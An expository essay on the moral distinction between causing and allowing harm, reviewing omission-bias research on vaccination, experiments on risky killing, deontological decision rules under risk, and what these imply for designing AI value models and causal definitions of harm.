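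But the last row is also a problem for the defender. A vaccine that sometimes fails doesn't kill anybody, so a special objection to causing deaths gives no reason to refuse it, yet people still stopped well short of 9. For their own child, they fell short by 3.5 deaths when the vaccine had lethal side effects and by 1.9 when it only failed. So more than half of the reluctance remained when the vaccine caused no deaths, and about two thirds remained for the law. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, which stopped at 10, so confused or careless answers could easily pull the average below the correct figure but could hardly raise it above.

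Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argue that experiments like this gave a misleading impression of widespread opposition to vaccination. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine were equally risky. Clear majorities in both groups chose to vaccinate, although a general preference for inaction should have led most people to refuse. In follow-up studies, few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. Connolly and Reb conclude that there is no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important part in vaccination decisions.

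Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data in which they still found omission bias. They acknowledge that some people show a bias towards action instead, but argue that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority have it. They also think people mostly object to causing harm directly, rather than to acting as such.

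The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most people can choose to vaccinate while a minority refuses a vaccine that would reduce the risk, and the success of a vaccination programme may depend on that minority. The average is the wrong measure for someone collecting choices to train a value model, because a population in which most people compare risks and some avoid acting can produce the same average as one in which everyone gives a little extra weight to the deaths they cause.

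In real life, parents may also refuse a vaccine simply because they believe it is riskier than the disease. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against vaccinating children for whooping cough. Parents who didn't vaccinate tended to think that the vaccine was more dangerous. Parents who refuse for this reason may be wrong about the facts, but they are not preferring an omission they think is more harmful.

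### Regret and normality

Expected regret is probably the most plausible alternative explanation for people's own choices. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, varied whether decision makers would learn the outcome. In the vaccination case, people tolerated less risk from the vaccine when they would learn the result. A parent's learning the result doesn't change the child's risk of harm, so this finding suggests that people were also protecting themselves.

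Expecting regret can lead people to act as well as to do nothing. Connolly and Reb found that some people vaccinated because they expected to regret an unvaccinated child falling ill, while others refused because they expected to regret harm from the vaccine. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a study of parents' reluctance to vaccinate, found that omission bias was linked to the guilt parents expected to feel about side effects. Parents with a stronger omission bias also trusted medical providers less. The study can't show which of these attitudes came first.

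When Jamison and colleagues asked about regret, people surprisingly thought that John and Ellen would regret their silence slightly more than their harmful acts. But the question was about how a cheat or a liar would feel, and perhaps people assumed that anyone who actively harmed someone had fewer scruples. We can learn little from their answers about how parents expect to feel about a vaccine.

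In any case, Ritov and Baron don't think regret would justify refusing. The parent feels the regret while the child takes the risk, so they call letting regret decide a kind of selfishness. That is harsh on frightened parents, whose distress is real and whose fear of regret may partly be fear for the child. But regret still fails as a justification, because a parent who chose the larger risk of death for a child to avoid guilt could hardly tell the child so.

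People who choose not to act may be avoiding unusual behaviour rather than action itself. Prentice and Koehler suggest in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* that what researchers call omission bias is sometimes a preference for what is normal. The two biases favour different choices in places where almost everyone vaccinates, because not vaccinating is unusual there. Baron and Ritov found a small bias towards what is normal, but it couldn't account for their results. What people see as normal may also depend on someone's job. Ritov and Baron mention earlier experiments in which people favoured action when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility.

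Doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, so a preference for the status quo could be another explanation. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated this preference from a preference for not acting by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred not to act, even though this meant accepting the change.

### When the person at risk is also the person protected

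The strongest arguments for the doctrine of doing and allowing are for protecting people like the man on the road in Rescue II, whom the rescuers would kill for the benefit of others. But in Ritov and Baron's epidemic, the child who bears the risk of the vaccine also gets the benefit. If the vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000 and the flu kills 10, vaccinating halves the child's own risk of death, and a parent is supposed to decide in the child's interest.

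Ritov and Baron generalize the argument. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance picks the victims from the same population either way. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so they would all prefer you to act.

In this general form the argument would also justify driving over the man in Rescue II. If the six people didn't know which of them would be stuck on the road, each would want the rescuers to drive on, because that would cut their chance of death from five in six to one in six. But the man on the road does know where he is, and he never agreed to take that chance. He keeps his right to object, whatever the six would have chosen without knowing their positions. In the vaccine case the ignorance is real, because when parents decide, no one can tell which children the side effects would kill. Each child is also in danger from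 the flu.

Causing children's deaths with a vaccine doesn't necessarily mean that anyone wronged the children. A defender could point out afterwards that nearly all of them would have survived the flu, which is why their deaths count as caused rather than allowed. But a surgeon whose operation halves a patient's risk of death may also kill a patient who would have survived without it, and few people think the surgeon should therefore have refused to operate. Killing is hard to justify because people have a right not to be sacrificed, and a child who takes a smaller risk in place of a larger one has not been sacrificed.

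The argument depends on the details, and with different facts the doctrine has more force:

- If a test could identify the children whom the vaccine would kill, giving it to one of them would mean killing a particular child who gains nothing. Ritov and Baron told participants about a susceptible group that no test could find, and people became more reluctant. Since each child's overall risk was the same as before, the doctrine doesn't support that extra reluctance.
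- If the disease is mild in children but dangerous to their grandparents, vaccinating a child may increase the child's risk in order to protect other people. The child then has something like the complaint of the man on the road.
- If the patient is an adult, their authority over their own body includes the right to turn down a treatment that would be good for them. This is an objection to forcing them to have it, and gives them no reason to think that refusing is the better choice.

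People also seem to avoid acting when only their own body is at stake. In another of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, 48 people considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage. The participants answered as a doctor, as a patient and as a public health official. In total, 13% of their answers favoured doing nothing, the riskier option. When the experimenters swapped the percentages, only 2% of answers favoured the treatment, which was then riskier.

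The patients did not differ significantly from the doctors and officials. A patient who accepts the treatment violates nobody's rights, so respect for other people's rights can't explain why a patient would keep the larger risk. One participant said that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". The effect may have different causes in the three roles, but the simplest explanation is that the same reluctance to be responsible causes it in all three.

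### When "bias" is the right word

For Spranca and colleagues, a habit of thought is a bias if it keeps people from reaching their own goals, and those goals can include helping others. Someone can therefore be biased without admitting it, even after careful thought. But whether a choice is biased depends on the person's goals. If a parent's only aim is to keep a child alive, and the parent understands the figures but still picks the 10 in 10,000 risk over the 5 in 10,000 risk, it is fair to call the choice biased because it defeats that aim.

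It is less fair to call the students biased for thinking John's silence less immoral than his recommendation. Lendl got the same stomach ache in both endings, so they weren't choosing between more and less harm, and it isn't clear which of their goals the judgment frustrated. Spranca and colleagues call the judgment a bias because they accept Bennett's argument that the difference between acts and omissions is morally irrelevant. Someone who accepts Foot's or Quinn's account would call the same ratings correct.

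Spranca and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that people might make better moral judgments overall by consistently honouring the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to work out the ideal answer each time. In that case, omission bias would not necessarily be an error. They think this is unlikely, and suspect that the distinction survives because it is convenient. People who hold themselves responsible only for harmful acts can feel blameless while ignoring suffering they could easily relieve. That is a reason to be suspicious of how lenient people are about omissions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to be strict about killing.

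### Diagnostic questions

For any particular choice, three questions help to separate a moral judgment from a preference for not acting. Answering them doesn't require settling the general debate about killing and letting die.

One test is whether people endorse the asymmetry on reflection. An experimenter can show them the act and the omission together, point out what the two have in common, and ask whether the remaining difference should matter. About two thirds of the students who compared John's endings side by side still distinguished between them, but some strongly rejected the distinction, and one wrote that "indifference to evil is evil". Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two harmful choices together, the total harm affected their approval but the difference between doing and allowing did not. The experimenter should also ask about the actual trade-off. Many people would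 agree that killing is worse than letting die, but a parent might find it much harder to agree that a child should face twice the risk of death so that the parent doesn't have to act. Endorsement doesn't prove that the asymmetry is justified, since people can be attached to excuses, but if they give it up as soon as they see it, there is little reason to preserve it on their behalf.

One way to separate a moral judgment from a preference for not acting is to ask whether the people at risk would accept the act, given their actual situation and whatever anyone can find out about their chances. The man on the road would insist on the rule against driving over him. The children in the epidemic, or someone deciding purely for their sake, would want the vaccine. When the people who would suffer from an act also have the most to lose from inaction, a refusal to act needs some justification other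 than their rights. When some of them would gain and others would lose, their answers will differ, and the doctrine is meant to protect the objections of those who would lose.

An omission may seem less bad than an act only because intention or certainty differs between them. Omissions often leave more to chance. One student thought that Ellen's silence was less bad than her lie because the police might still have blamed the right driver. That is a reasonable point about probability, but it would apply equally to two acts with different chances of causing harm. Certainty also differs in the tennis story. When John stays silent, he knows that a warning would have changed Lendl's order, but when he recommends the dressing first, he doesn't know what Lendl would otherwise have chosen. A fairer pair of cases would state that the harm is certain to follow from either the act or the omission, that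 a different choice would certainly prevent it, and that the person wants it equally in both. If people then judge the two alike, they were responding to likelihood or malice in the original cases, and a value model can represent those directly without a separate rule about acts and omissions.

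## Working out what the distinction implies for risky choices

Someone who believes that programme C would cause 400 deaths, and that causing deaths is worse than allowing them, still needs another reason to prefer programme D, which has a two-in-three chance of causing 600.

### Why the extra weight cancels

Let each death count for 1 if the chooser allows it and for w if the chooser causes it, where w is greater than 1. If both programmes cause deaths, their expected costs are:

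- C: 400 × w = 400w
- D: 2/3 × 600 × w = 400w

The totals are equal whatever w is, so the extra weight makes both programmes look worse without favouring either, just as loss aversion does in prospect theory. It would favour D only if C's deaths counted as caused and D's as allowed, but the students read that people "will die" under both.

The weight does make a difference if the officials can refuse both programmes. Doing nothing allows 600 deaths, each with a weight of 1, so anyone who sets w above 1.5 should prefer it to C and D. An experimenter could offer that third option. If hardly anyone took it, few people could be treating both programmes as killing and giving killing a weight above 1.5.

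Colombo fills the gap by claiming that people gamble to avoid doing harm but choose the safe option when they would only be allowing it. The explanation is that doing harm is more objectionable, but w already represents that and cancels out. Thinking that allowing harm is less serious might make people indifferent between A and B, but 72% of the students chose A.

### Reasons to gamble

D offers a chance of killing nobody, so someone with a special objection to causing death for certain might prefer it. We can represent this objection as a fixed penalty k for killing anyone, however many people die. The expected disvalue is then 400w + k for C and 400w + 2k/3 for D, where the penalty applies only if the gamble fails. D is better by k/3 only because the deaths are caused.

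This penalty is the most direct way to derive a preference for D from the moral distinction, but it is hard to justify. If k equals the weight of 30 caused deaths, the chooser would accept a gamble that kills up to 10 more people on average than the certain option, such as a two-in-three chance of 615 deaths. The people at risk could reasonably ask why ten more of them should die, on average, to give an official a chance of causing no deaths. On Foot's and Quinn's accounts, each victim has a right not to be killed, so the 400th killing wrongs someone as much as the first. The penalty also gives no reason to choose A over B, since neither programme in the "saved" version is supposed to involve killing.

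Someone might instead care less about each further death. Suppose the first 300 deaths count fully and later ones count half. C then counts as 300 + 50 = 350 deaths, and D as two thirds of (300 + 150), which is 300, so D is better. But this weighting doesn't depend on whether the chooser causes the deaths, and it also makes B better than A, because 400 people die under A too. To prefer A to B and D to C, the chooser has to count survivors in one version and deaths in the other, which is the prospect theory explanation that the moral account was supposed to replace.

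Declining concern is also hard to defend as a principle. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, point out that it conflicts with the common view that everyone has equal moral worth. They also mention research on psychic numbing, which suggests that people respond more to one person's suffering than to the suffering of many. Declining concern may therefore describe how people feel about large numbers, but that doesn't justify letting more people die.

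### Whether anyone knows who will die

If nobody knows in advance who the 400 victims of C will be, each of the 600 people has a 400-in-600, or two-in-three, risk of dying under C, the same as under D. Nobody at risk has a reason to prefer either programme for their own sake. People often defend the gamble, D, because it gives everyone a chance, but that defence applies equally to C.

The programmes do differ in how they link people's fates. Under D, a couple among the 600 would both survive with probability 1/3 and both die with probability 2/3. Under C, those probabilities are about 1/9 and 4/9. A couple who couldn't bear to be separated might choose D, while parents who wanted at least one of them to survive for their children might choose C. Both reasons make sense, but neither depends on whether the programme causes the deaths or allows them.

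If everyone knows who the 400 are, people's interests conflict. Suppose the 400 live in one town and the 200 survivors in another. C saves everyone in the second town and no one in the first, whereas D gives each person in both towns a one-in-three chance of survival. The 400 can complain that C abandons them, and the 200 that D endangers them. Someone who thinks chances should be equal might choose D, and someone who thinks people shouldn't lose a secure position might choose C.

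If the programmes also cause the deaths, the people certain to die under C have a particularly strong objection to it. This version of the certainty objection concerns what happens to the victims, so it is easier to defend than an official's wish to avoid killing. But the original story doesn't identify anybody, and its wording gives readers no reason to think of the victims as identified in one version but not the other. A hidden fact that settled who would die, such as an untested blood type, wouldn't support the objection either, because as far as anyone could tell each person's risk would still be two in three.

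### How many lives justify a killing

Whatever people ought to think about risky killing, experiments can show whether they become more willing to gamble when they would be causing the deaths. The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless and the psychologists Arseny Ryazanov and Craig McKenzie have studied this with several colleagues. They begin with three moral views:

- Consequentialism judges acts only by their results, so it permits killing one person to save two if nothing else is at stake.
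- Absolute deontology forbids killing an innocent person however many lives it would save.
- Threshold deontology also forbids killing, but allows exceptions when the benefit is large enough.

Philosophers usually reserve the exceptions for catastrophes, such as the destruction of a city. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary people set the threshold lower. In their first study, 110 Americans read about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack with a plan that involves killing one or more bystanders. The participants rated whether he should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

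| Harry's plan | Average rating | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.04 | 81% |

Consistent consequentialists would support every plan, and consistent absolutists would oppose at least the first three. No mixture of these two groups would produce a rise from 27% to 80%, so many people must hold some other view. Each participant judged only one plan, so the study doesn't show where any individual's threshold lies. It also had fewer than 31 people per plan.

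The first two plans each save one more person than they kill, yet people were much less opposed to the second. They seem to care about the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rather than the difference. Another study kept the ratio fixed and found that responses almost didn't change with scale, averaging −0.16 for killing 1 to save 2, 0.00 for killing 10 to save 20, and 0.27 for killing 100 to save 200. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues think this may be rational, because killing 100 to save 200 looks like 100 separate trades of one life for two.

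Someone who counts each death they cause w times will kill n people to save m whenever the ratio m/n is greater than w, so the weight w is equivalent to a threshold on that ratio. The weight has to apply specifically to one's own killings, since the terrorists would also kill people if Harry did nothing. These results therefore support the simple model in which the weight cancels, at least when the outcomes are certain.

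### Uncertain killing and uncertain saving

Ryazanov and colleagues then made the killing uncertain. In their scenario, a missile is heading for a house, and Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket whose explosion might kill people in a field. Each of 616 participants judged one version. Some read that the rocket would certainly kill one person, for example, and others that it had a 1% chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

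People cared about the expected ratio, which is the expected number of lives saved divided by the expected number lost. Their average rating was 1.41 when Bob would save 1.25 people for each person he killed, and 2.97 when he would save five. The probability of killing made no clear difference. The average was 2.18 when there was a 1% chance of killing people and 2.00 when killing them was certain.

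Participants treated a certain killing and a small chance of many killings almost alike, as we would expect from the equation 400w = 400w. This is a problem for Colombo's hypothesis. If people gamble to avoid causing death for certain, they should have been more willing to let Bob fire when he might not kill anyone.

The results were different when the killing was certain but the benefit was not. In another study with 603 participants, the missile itself had between a 1% and a 100% chance of hitting people. When Bob would have to kill four people to stop a missile that would certainly kill five, 72% thought he should. When the missile had a 1% chance of killing 500, only 27% did, although the expected number saved was still five. Ryazanov and colleagues describe this as aversion to uncertain saving. That is a fair description, but in the second case there is a 99% chance that nobody needed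 saving and Bob killed four people without saving anyone. A treatment with a 1% chance of curing 500 sick people would be different, because those people would certainly need a cure.

Students given the disease problem had to choose between two programmes rather than judge one alone. Nelkin and colleagues report an experiment that is closer to this and more favourable to Colombo. One rocket would save two people and certainly kill one bystander, and another would save two people but have a 25% chance of killing four bystanders. The two rockets got almost the same ratings from participants who judged only one, but participants who had to choose preferred the one that might kill four. When spreading the risk among more people raised the expected number of deaths, this preference disappeared but did not reverse, so some participants would apparently accept more deaths on average to spread the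 risk.

This is like choosing D over C, except that spreading the risk cuts the most endangered person's chance of death from 100% to 25%. In the disease problem, each person's chance of death is two in three under either option. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have both rockets endanger the same four bystanders. The first would certainly kill one of them at random, and the second would have a 25% chance of killing all four. If people still chose the second rocket, they would be avoiding certain killing, as Colombo's hypothesis requires. If they no longer preferred it, they had probably been trying to avoid leaving one person with no chance of survival.

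When the choice was between a certain and an uncertain rescue, people favoured the certain one whether they judged the plans separately or together. But as Nelkin and colleagues describe the options, Bob could either save two people for certain or take a 25% chance of saving four. The certain rescue would save more people on average, two rather than one, so people could prefer it without disliking uncertainty.

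### Raising a risk that is already high

In the cases so far, the bystanders were safe until someone acted. In the 2021 experiments, Ryazanov and colleagues varied how much danger the bystanders were already in. Harry could save two people by adding 25 percentage points to the risk facing four bystanders, which would kill one more person on average. The average rating was 1.55 when this raised the risk from 0% to 25%, but −0.55 when it raised the risk from 75% to 100%.

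They then describe a choice between two groups of four bystanders. Harry could either raise one group's risk from 0% to some number or raise the other group's risk from that number to 100%.

| Possible changes in risk | Expected deaths added | Average ratings, judged separately | When people had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% or 50–100% | 2 or 2 | 0.92 and −1.10 | Preferred 0–50% |
| 0–85% or 85–100% | 3.4 or 0.6 | −0.69 and −0.24 | Preferred 0–85% |
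| 0–95% or 95–100% | 3.8 or 0.2 | −1.85 and 0.75 | No clear preference |

In the last row, people who judged the plans separately supported raising a risk from 95% to 100% and opposed raising one from 0% to 95%. When they compared the plans, they had no clear preference on average, although the second kills 19 times as many people. Their answers varied widely, so the average doesn't mean that most individuals were indifferent.

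Ryazanov and colleagues treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments, though they acknowledge that this needs more scrutiny. The interpretation is doubtful here because seeing both plans should have made it easier to notice that one leads to 3.6 more expected deaths, yet it moved people further from minimising deaths. Perhaps they were understandably reluctant to remove someone's last chance of survival, but the people in the safe group could object that Harry was taking near-certain survival from them to preserve a 5% chance for others. Experimenters who use side-by-side comparisons to find out what people endorse should therefore also ask for their reasons.

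### What the two explanations leave out

Nelkin and colleagues consider two explanations for the difference between uncertain killing and uncertain saving. If saving counts as a gain and killing as a loss, prospect theory can explain why people wanted saving to be certain. It also predicts that people will prefer uncertain killings to certain ones, but it doesn't explain why they showed this preference only when they compared plans directly, and not when they judged one plan at a time.

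Prospect theory also fits the results for small probabilities poorly. In its full form, it explains the appeal of lottery tickets by assuming that people give small chances too much weight. A 1% chance of saving 500 people should then have been attractive, but it was the least popular version of Bob's choice.

The deontological explanation builds on the doctrine of doing and allowing. It adds that we have some freedom in how we help others, so Bob may prefer a certain rescue and has no duty to spread chances of survival over more people. But imposing a serious risk of death is wrong in itself, just as killing is. On this view, both of Bob's risky plans seem objectionable when judged alone, and people don't notice that one spreads the risk until they see the two together. This fits the results better, but it relies on an extra assumption about what people notice. The freedom to prefer a certain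 rescue also doesn't explain why so many people prefer it.

Neither explanation accounts for the results about existing risk. According to prospect theory, people are especially sensitive to changes near 0% and 100%, but approval fell steadily as the final risk rose. It also fell when the changes were from 5% to 50% and from 50% to 95%, so certainty can't fully explain the results. In a matching problem about investments, the starting risk made no difference. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people might have a stronger right against having their risk of death raised to 100% than to 50%, even when the increase is smaller. They acknowledge that deontologists haven't yet explained why such a right would exist.

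People's responses also differed between stories, and the difference is unexplained. They were roughly neutral about Harry killing one person to save two, but favoured Bob killing four to save five. Nelkin and colleagues think people are more willing to act in concrete stories. Another possible reason is that Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, whereas the deaths in Bob's case are a side effect of destroying the missile. Someone who thinks it is worse to intend a death than to foresee one could reasonably treat the cases differently.

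### Rules for uncertain killing

Experiments can't settle what people should do when they might kill someone. Lazar says in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have been slow to address decisions under risk. An absolute rule against killing shows the difficulty. If killing is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of killing someone is infinitely bad too, so driving carefully to work is as bad as murder, and programmes C and D are equally unacceptable.

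Ignoring small chances, an obvious repair, creates something like a framing effect of its own, as Barrington (2022) shows in *Deontological decision theory*. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, are thinking of testing identical missiles, and both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's also has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building, but that chance is split equally between one with 99 people inside and one with 101. The rule forbids Boris to fire but permits Doris to, because each of her 0.002 chances is below the threshold, even though the overall danger is the same.

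Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, has two steps:

1. Work out how badly each option is expected to violate the agent's duties, and remove any option that falls below a fixed limit.
2. Of the options that remain, choose the one with the best expected results overall.

In Barrington's example, each killing scores −10 million and the limit is −1,000. A car with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone scores −10, so its owner may drive it if the trip is worth the risk. A car with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores −10,000, which is below the limit, so no benefit can justify driving it.

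This rule doesn't favour the gamble in the disease problem. If the programmes only allow deaths, neither violates the duty not to kill, so both pass the filter and tie at 400 expected deaths. If they cause deaths, C scores 400 × −10 million and D scores two thirds of 600 × −10 million. Both come to −4 billion, so both fail. Barrington leaves open what an agent should do when every option fails. If doing nothing were an option, it would pass a filter that covers only killing, and all 600 people would die.

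A different filter could separate C from D by limiting the chance of killing anyone. But the limit would have to be between two in three and certainty, so the filter would also permit a 60% chance of killing someone whenever the expected benefits were large enough. Few people who think killing is especially wrong would accept that.

The fixed limit also causes problems in larger programmes. If deaths from side effects count as violations, an injection with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone scores −10 and passes. A programme of a million such injections scores −10 million and fails, although each patient faces the same risk. Filtered Maximization therefore needs a principled way to decide what counts as one act. It also rejects killing one person to save 100, which 80% of participants in Harry's case accepted. A threshold on the ratio of people saved to people killed would fit their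 answers better, but the constraint would no longer be absolute.

Barrington identifies another weakness in the filter. Suppose 99 of a gun's 100 chambers are loaded, and firing it at someone might save many other people. The filter forbids pulling the trigger. But the agent could toss many coins and pull the trigger only if they all come up heads. The overall chance of killing is then tiny, so the filter allows the plan. Barrington finds this difficult to justify. The problem matters for anyone who follows the proposal in *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) to train AI systems with absolute constraints.

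One rival approach caps the total value of an action's ordinary benefits. Barrington calls it Bounded Maximization and attributes it to Lazar and Lee-Stronach's *Axiological absolutism and risk* (2019), which discusses the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. The value of preventing headaches can keep rising towards a ceiling, but it never reaches the value of a life. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

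If only minor benefits have a ceiling, A and B still tie, because each life counts fully. But suppose the ceiling also applies to saving lives, so that the duty not to kill always takes priority. For example, let saving n people be worth 1,000 × n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1,000. Saving 200 people is then worth about 167, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 125, so the sure option is better. It is still better if both programmes cause deaths, because the expected number of killings is the same and the choice therefore depends on the benefits.

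| Rule | If both programmes allow deaths | If both cause deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for caused deaths | Tie | Tie |
| Filtered Maximization | Both pass and tie | Both fail |
| Bounded Maximization, with a ceiling on lives saved | Sure option | Sure option |

Bounded Maximization at least gives an answer, but it has a serious drawback. Barrington imagines a charity president who will save five million lives by going to work and can drive either of two cars. One costs a dollar more to drive but would save one additional life. If the value of saving lives is already close to its ceiling, the dollar can count for more than that life. Concern is again declining, this time with each further person saved, and that decline has led to the opposite choice from the one most students made when they read that people would die.

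## Building the distinction into an AI's value model

Philosophers designed the doctrine of doing and allowing for people who might have to kill someone or let someone die. A developer can't assume that an AI should follow it too, because some of the reasons for it concern what is at stake for the person who acts, and an AI may have much less at stake.

### Which reasons apply to a machine

The reasons that concern victims also apply to AIs. If a driverless jeep runs over and kills the man on the road in Rescue II, he would still have lived if the jeep had never come. His complaint doesn't depend on whether the jeep is a moral agent, because he can also make it against the people who decided how the jeep would behave.

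The reasons that concern the agent's freedom mostly don't apply to an AI. In Woollard's example, Bob may let the boulder roll towards Victor because stopping it would kill him. A robot that blocks the boulder makes no such sacrifice, unless it has interests of its own. Its owner loses a robot, and someone whose delivery robot abandoned its round for every emergency could fairly complain, but the owner's loss is a much weaker excuse for not helping than the loss of Bob's life.

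A machine could therefore have the same strict rule against killing as a person, but a more demanding duty to rescue. This would narrow the gap between causing and allowing deaths without making killing any easier to justify. A value model that learns from what people excuse in each other might wrongly excuse a machine's failure to help as readily as people excuse the same failure in someone who is frightened or exhausted.

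Another reason to limit what machines do to prevent harm, unrelated to sacrifice, is that their mistakes can be repeated and exploited. If an AI system wrongly concludes that causing five deaths will prevent ten, thousands of copies can make the same mistake, whereas a person would make it once. Anyone who learns what persuades the system can also invent an emergency. It is usually easier to check whether a system is about to kill someone than whether its forecast of ten deaths is right. These considerations support a strict rule against killing and a requirement to get permission for drastic rescues, but they don't excuse a system that fails to raise the alarm when it could.

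People's reluctance to vaccinate seems to come partly from fear of blame and regret, but that fear gives an AI system no reason to avoid recommending a vaccine. If, as far as anyone can tell, a vaccine makes every child safer, the system should recommend it.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the January 2026 constitution it uses to train its Claude models. It asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and puts many limits on intervening against harms nobody has asked Claude to address. It also treats direct harm as worse than harm that someone else freely does with Claude's help. The constitution's absolute prohibitions are agent-relative constraints. For example, Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but it has no matching duty to do whatever would prevent one.

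In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a reorganised version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. One of the Spec's five values is harm minimisation, which on its own could include harm a model fails to prevent. But the Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, within OpenAI's boundaries and under human oversight. That seems to leave little room for a model to kill five people on its own initiative because it expects to save ten.

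### What people expect of robots

The public might hold machines to a different standard anyway. Many experiments use a story in which a train without brakes is about to crash in a coal mine and kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz describe earlier experiments in which people blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it, but blamed the robot more for leaving it.

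They and two colleagues then added drawings to the story. The difference appeared when the robot looked mechanical but not when it looked humanoid. Their group had also found that the difference can disappear when the text emphasises the victim, for example with "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of "switch the train onto the side rail". The expectation that robots should intervene can therefore itself depend on framing.

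Other studies suggest that people expect similar things of humans and machines but sometimes blame them differently. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, say that Malle's group found this pattern across thirteen studies, with humans blamed less than robots for doing nothing. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, found similar norms but different blame in a military dilemma. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* found no clear difference in morality ratings between human and AI decision-makers. Participants rated acting at 37.5 on average and not acting at 63.8, so they applied the asymmetry to both.

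One exception is the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save the people on the track is to push someone in front of the trolley. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023) reports that more people thought a robot should push the person than thought a human should. But people don't always expect machines to maximise lives or welfare. Chen and Xie mention research on scarce resources in which people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of total welfare.

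In their own experiment, Chen and Xie asked what engineers should program a robot to do, a question missing from earlier studies. They gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the mine story.

| Whom people judged | Switching is permissible | Switching is what they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
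| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People were less willing to sacrifice the one miner when the story mentioned the engineers. The evidence for this is clearer in comparison with the unprogrammed robot than with the repairman, where the 8-point gaps are borderline (p = 0.050 and 0.058). A clear majority favoured switching in every version. Chen and Xie also describe the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner", the kind of phrase that had previously removed differences between humans and robots.

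They suggest two explanations. The first is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and people may object to the rule more than to the single decision. The second is that people may object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this second objection across nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. People with the first objection want a stricter value model, but those with the second want a human to decide, however good the model is.

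A developer is in the engineers' position, so asking people what the engineers should do is more relevant than asking how much they would blame a robot. How much people blame an agent may partly depend on what kind of agent they are judging. People judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans by their apparent intentions, according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022).

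Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a news report of a fatal crash involving a partly automated car. It rated the blame 9.0 out of 10 when the automated system caused the crash and 8.3 when the human driver did. Chinese participants in an earlier study had given ratings of 7.9 and 7.4. The question about the automated system also covered its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may have been for the company.

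### Defining harm in a causal model

To apply any rule about causing deaths, a system needs a definition of harm that it can compute. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define counterfactual harm by comparing a decision with a baseline decision. Let Y be 1 if a person ends up well off and 0 if not. The expected harm of decision d, compared with baseline b, is:

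harm(d, b) = E[max(0, Y_b − Y_d)]

E means the average over everything the system is uncertain about. For deaths, the formula gives the probability that the person would live under b but die under d. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

Like Hitchcock's defaults, the formula doesn't determine what counts as doing harm, because the answer depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, a system that does nothing can never harm anyone. If the baseline is giving the antidote, a bodyguard who withholds it harms the victim.

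Counterfactual harm also gives the wrong result when someone else would have caused the same death. By this measure, the Gestapo officer does his prisoner no harm, because a colleague would have tortured the prisoner to death anyway. A definition of causal harm can fix this by adapting the test from the bodyguard case. We change the agent's decision to its default, keep everyone else's behaviour as it actually was, and see whether the victim still dies.

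Let A = 1 if the officer tortures the prisoner, C = 1 if the colleague does, and D = 1 if the prisoner dies. The colleague acts if and only if the officer doesn't, so C = not-A. The prisoner dies if either acts, so D = A or C. In the actual case, the officer tortures the prisoner, so A = 1, C = 0 and D = 1.

- Counterfactual harm: set A to 0 and let the colleague respond. C becomes 1 and D stays at 1, so the officer did no harm.
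- Causal harm: set A to 0 and hold C at 0. D becomes 0, so the officer did harm.

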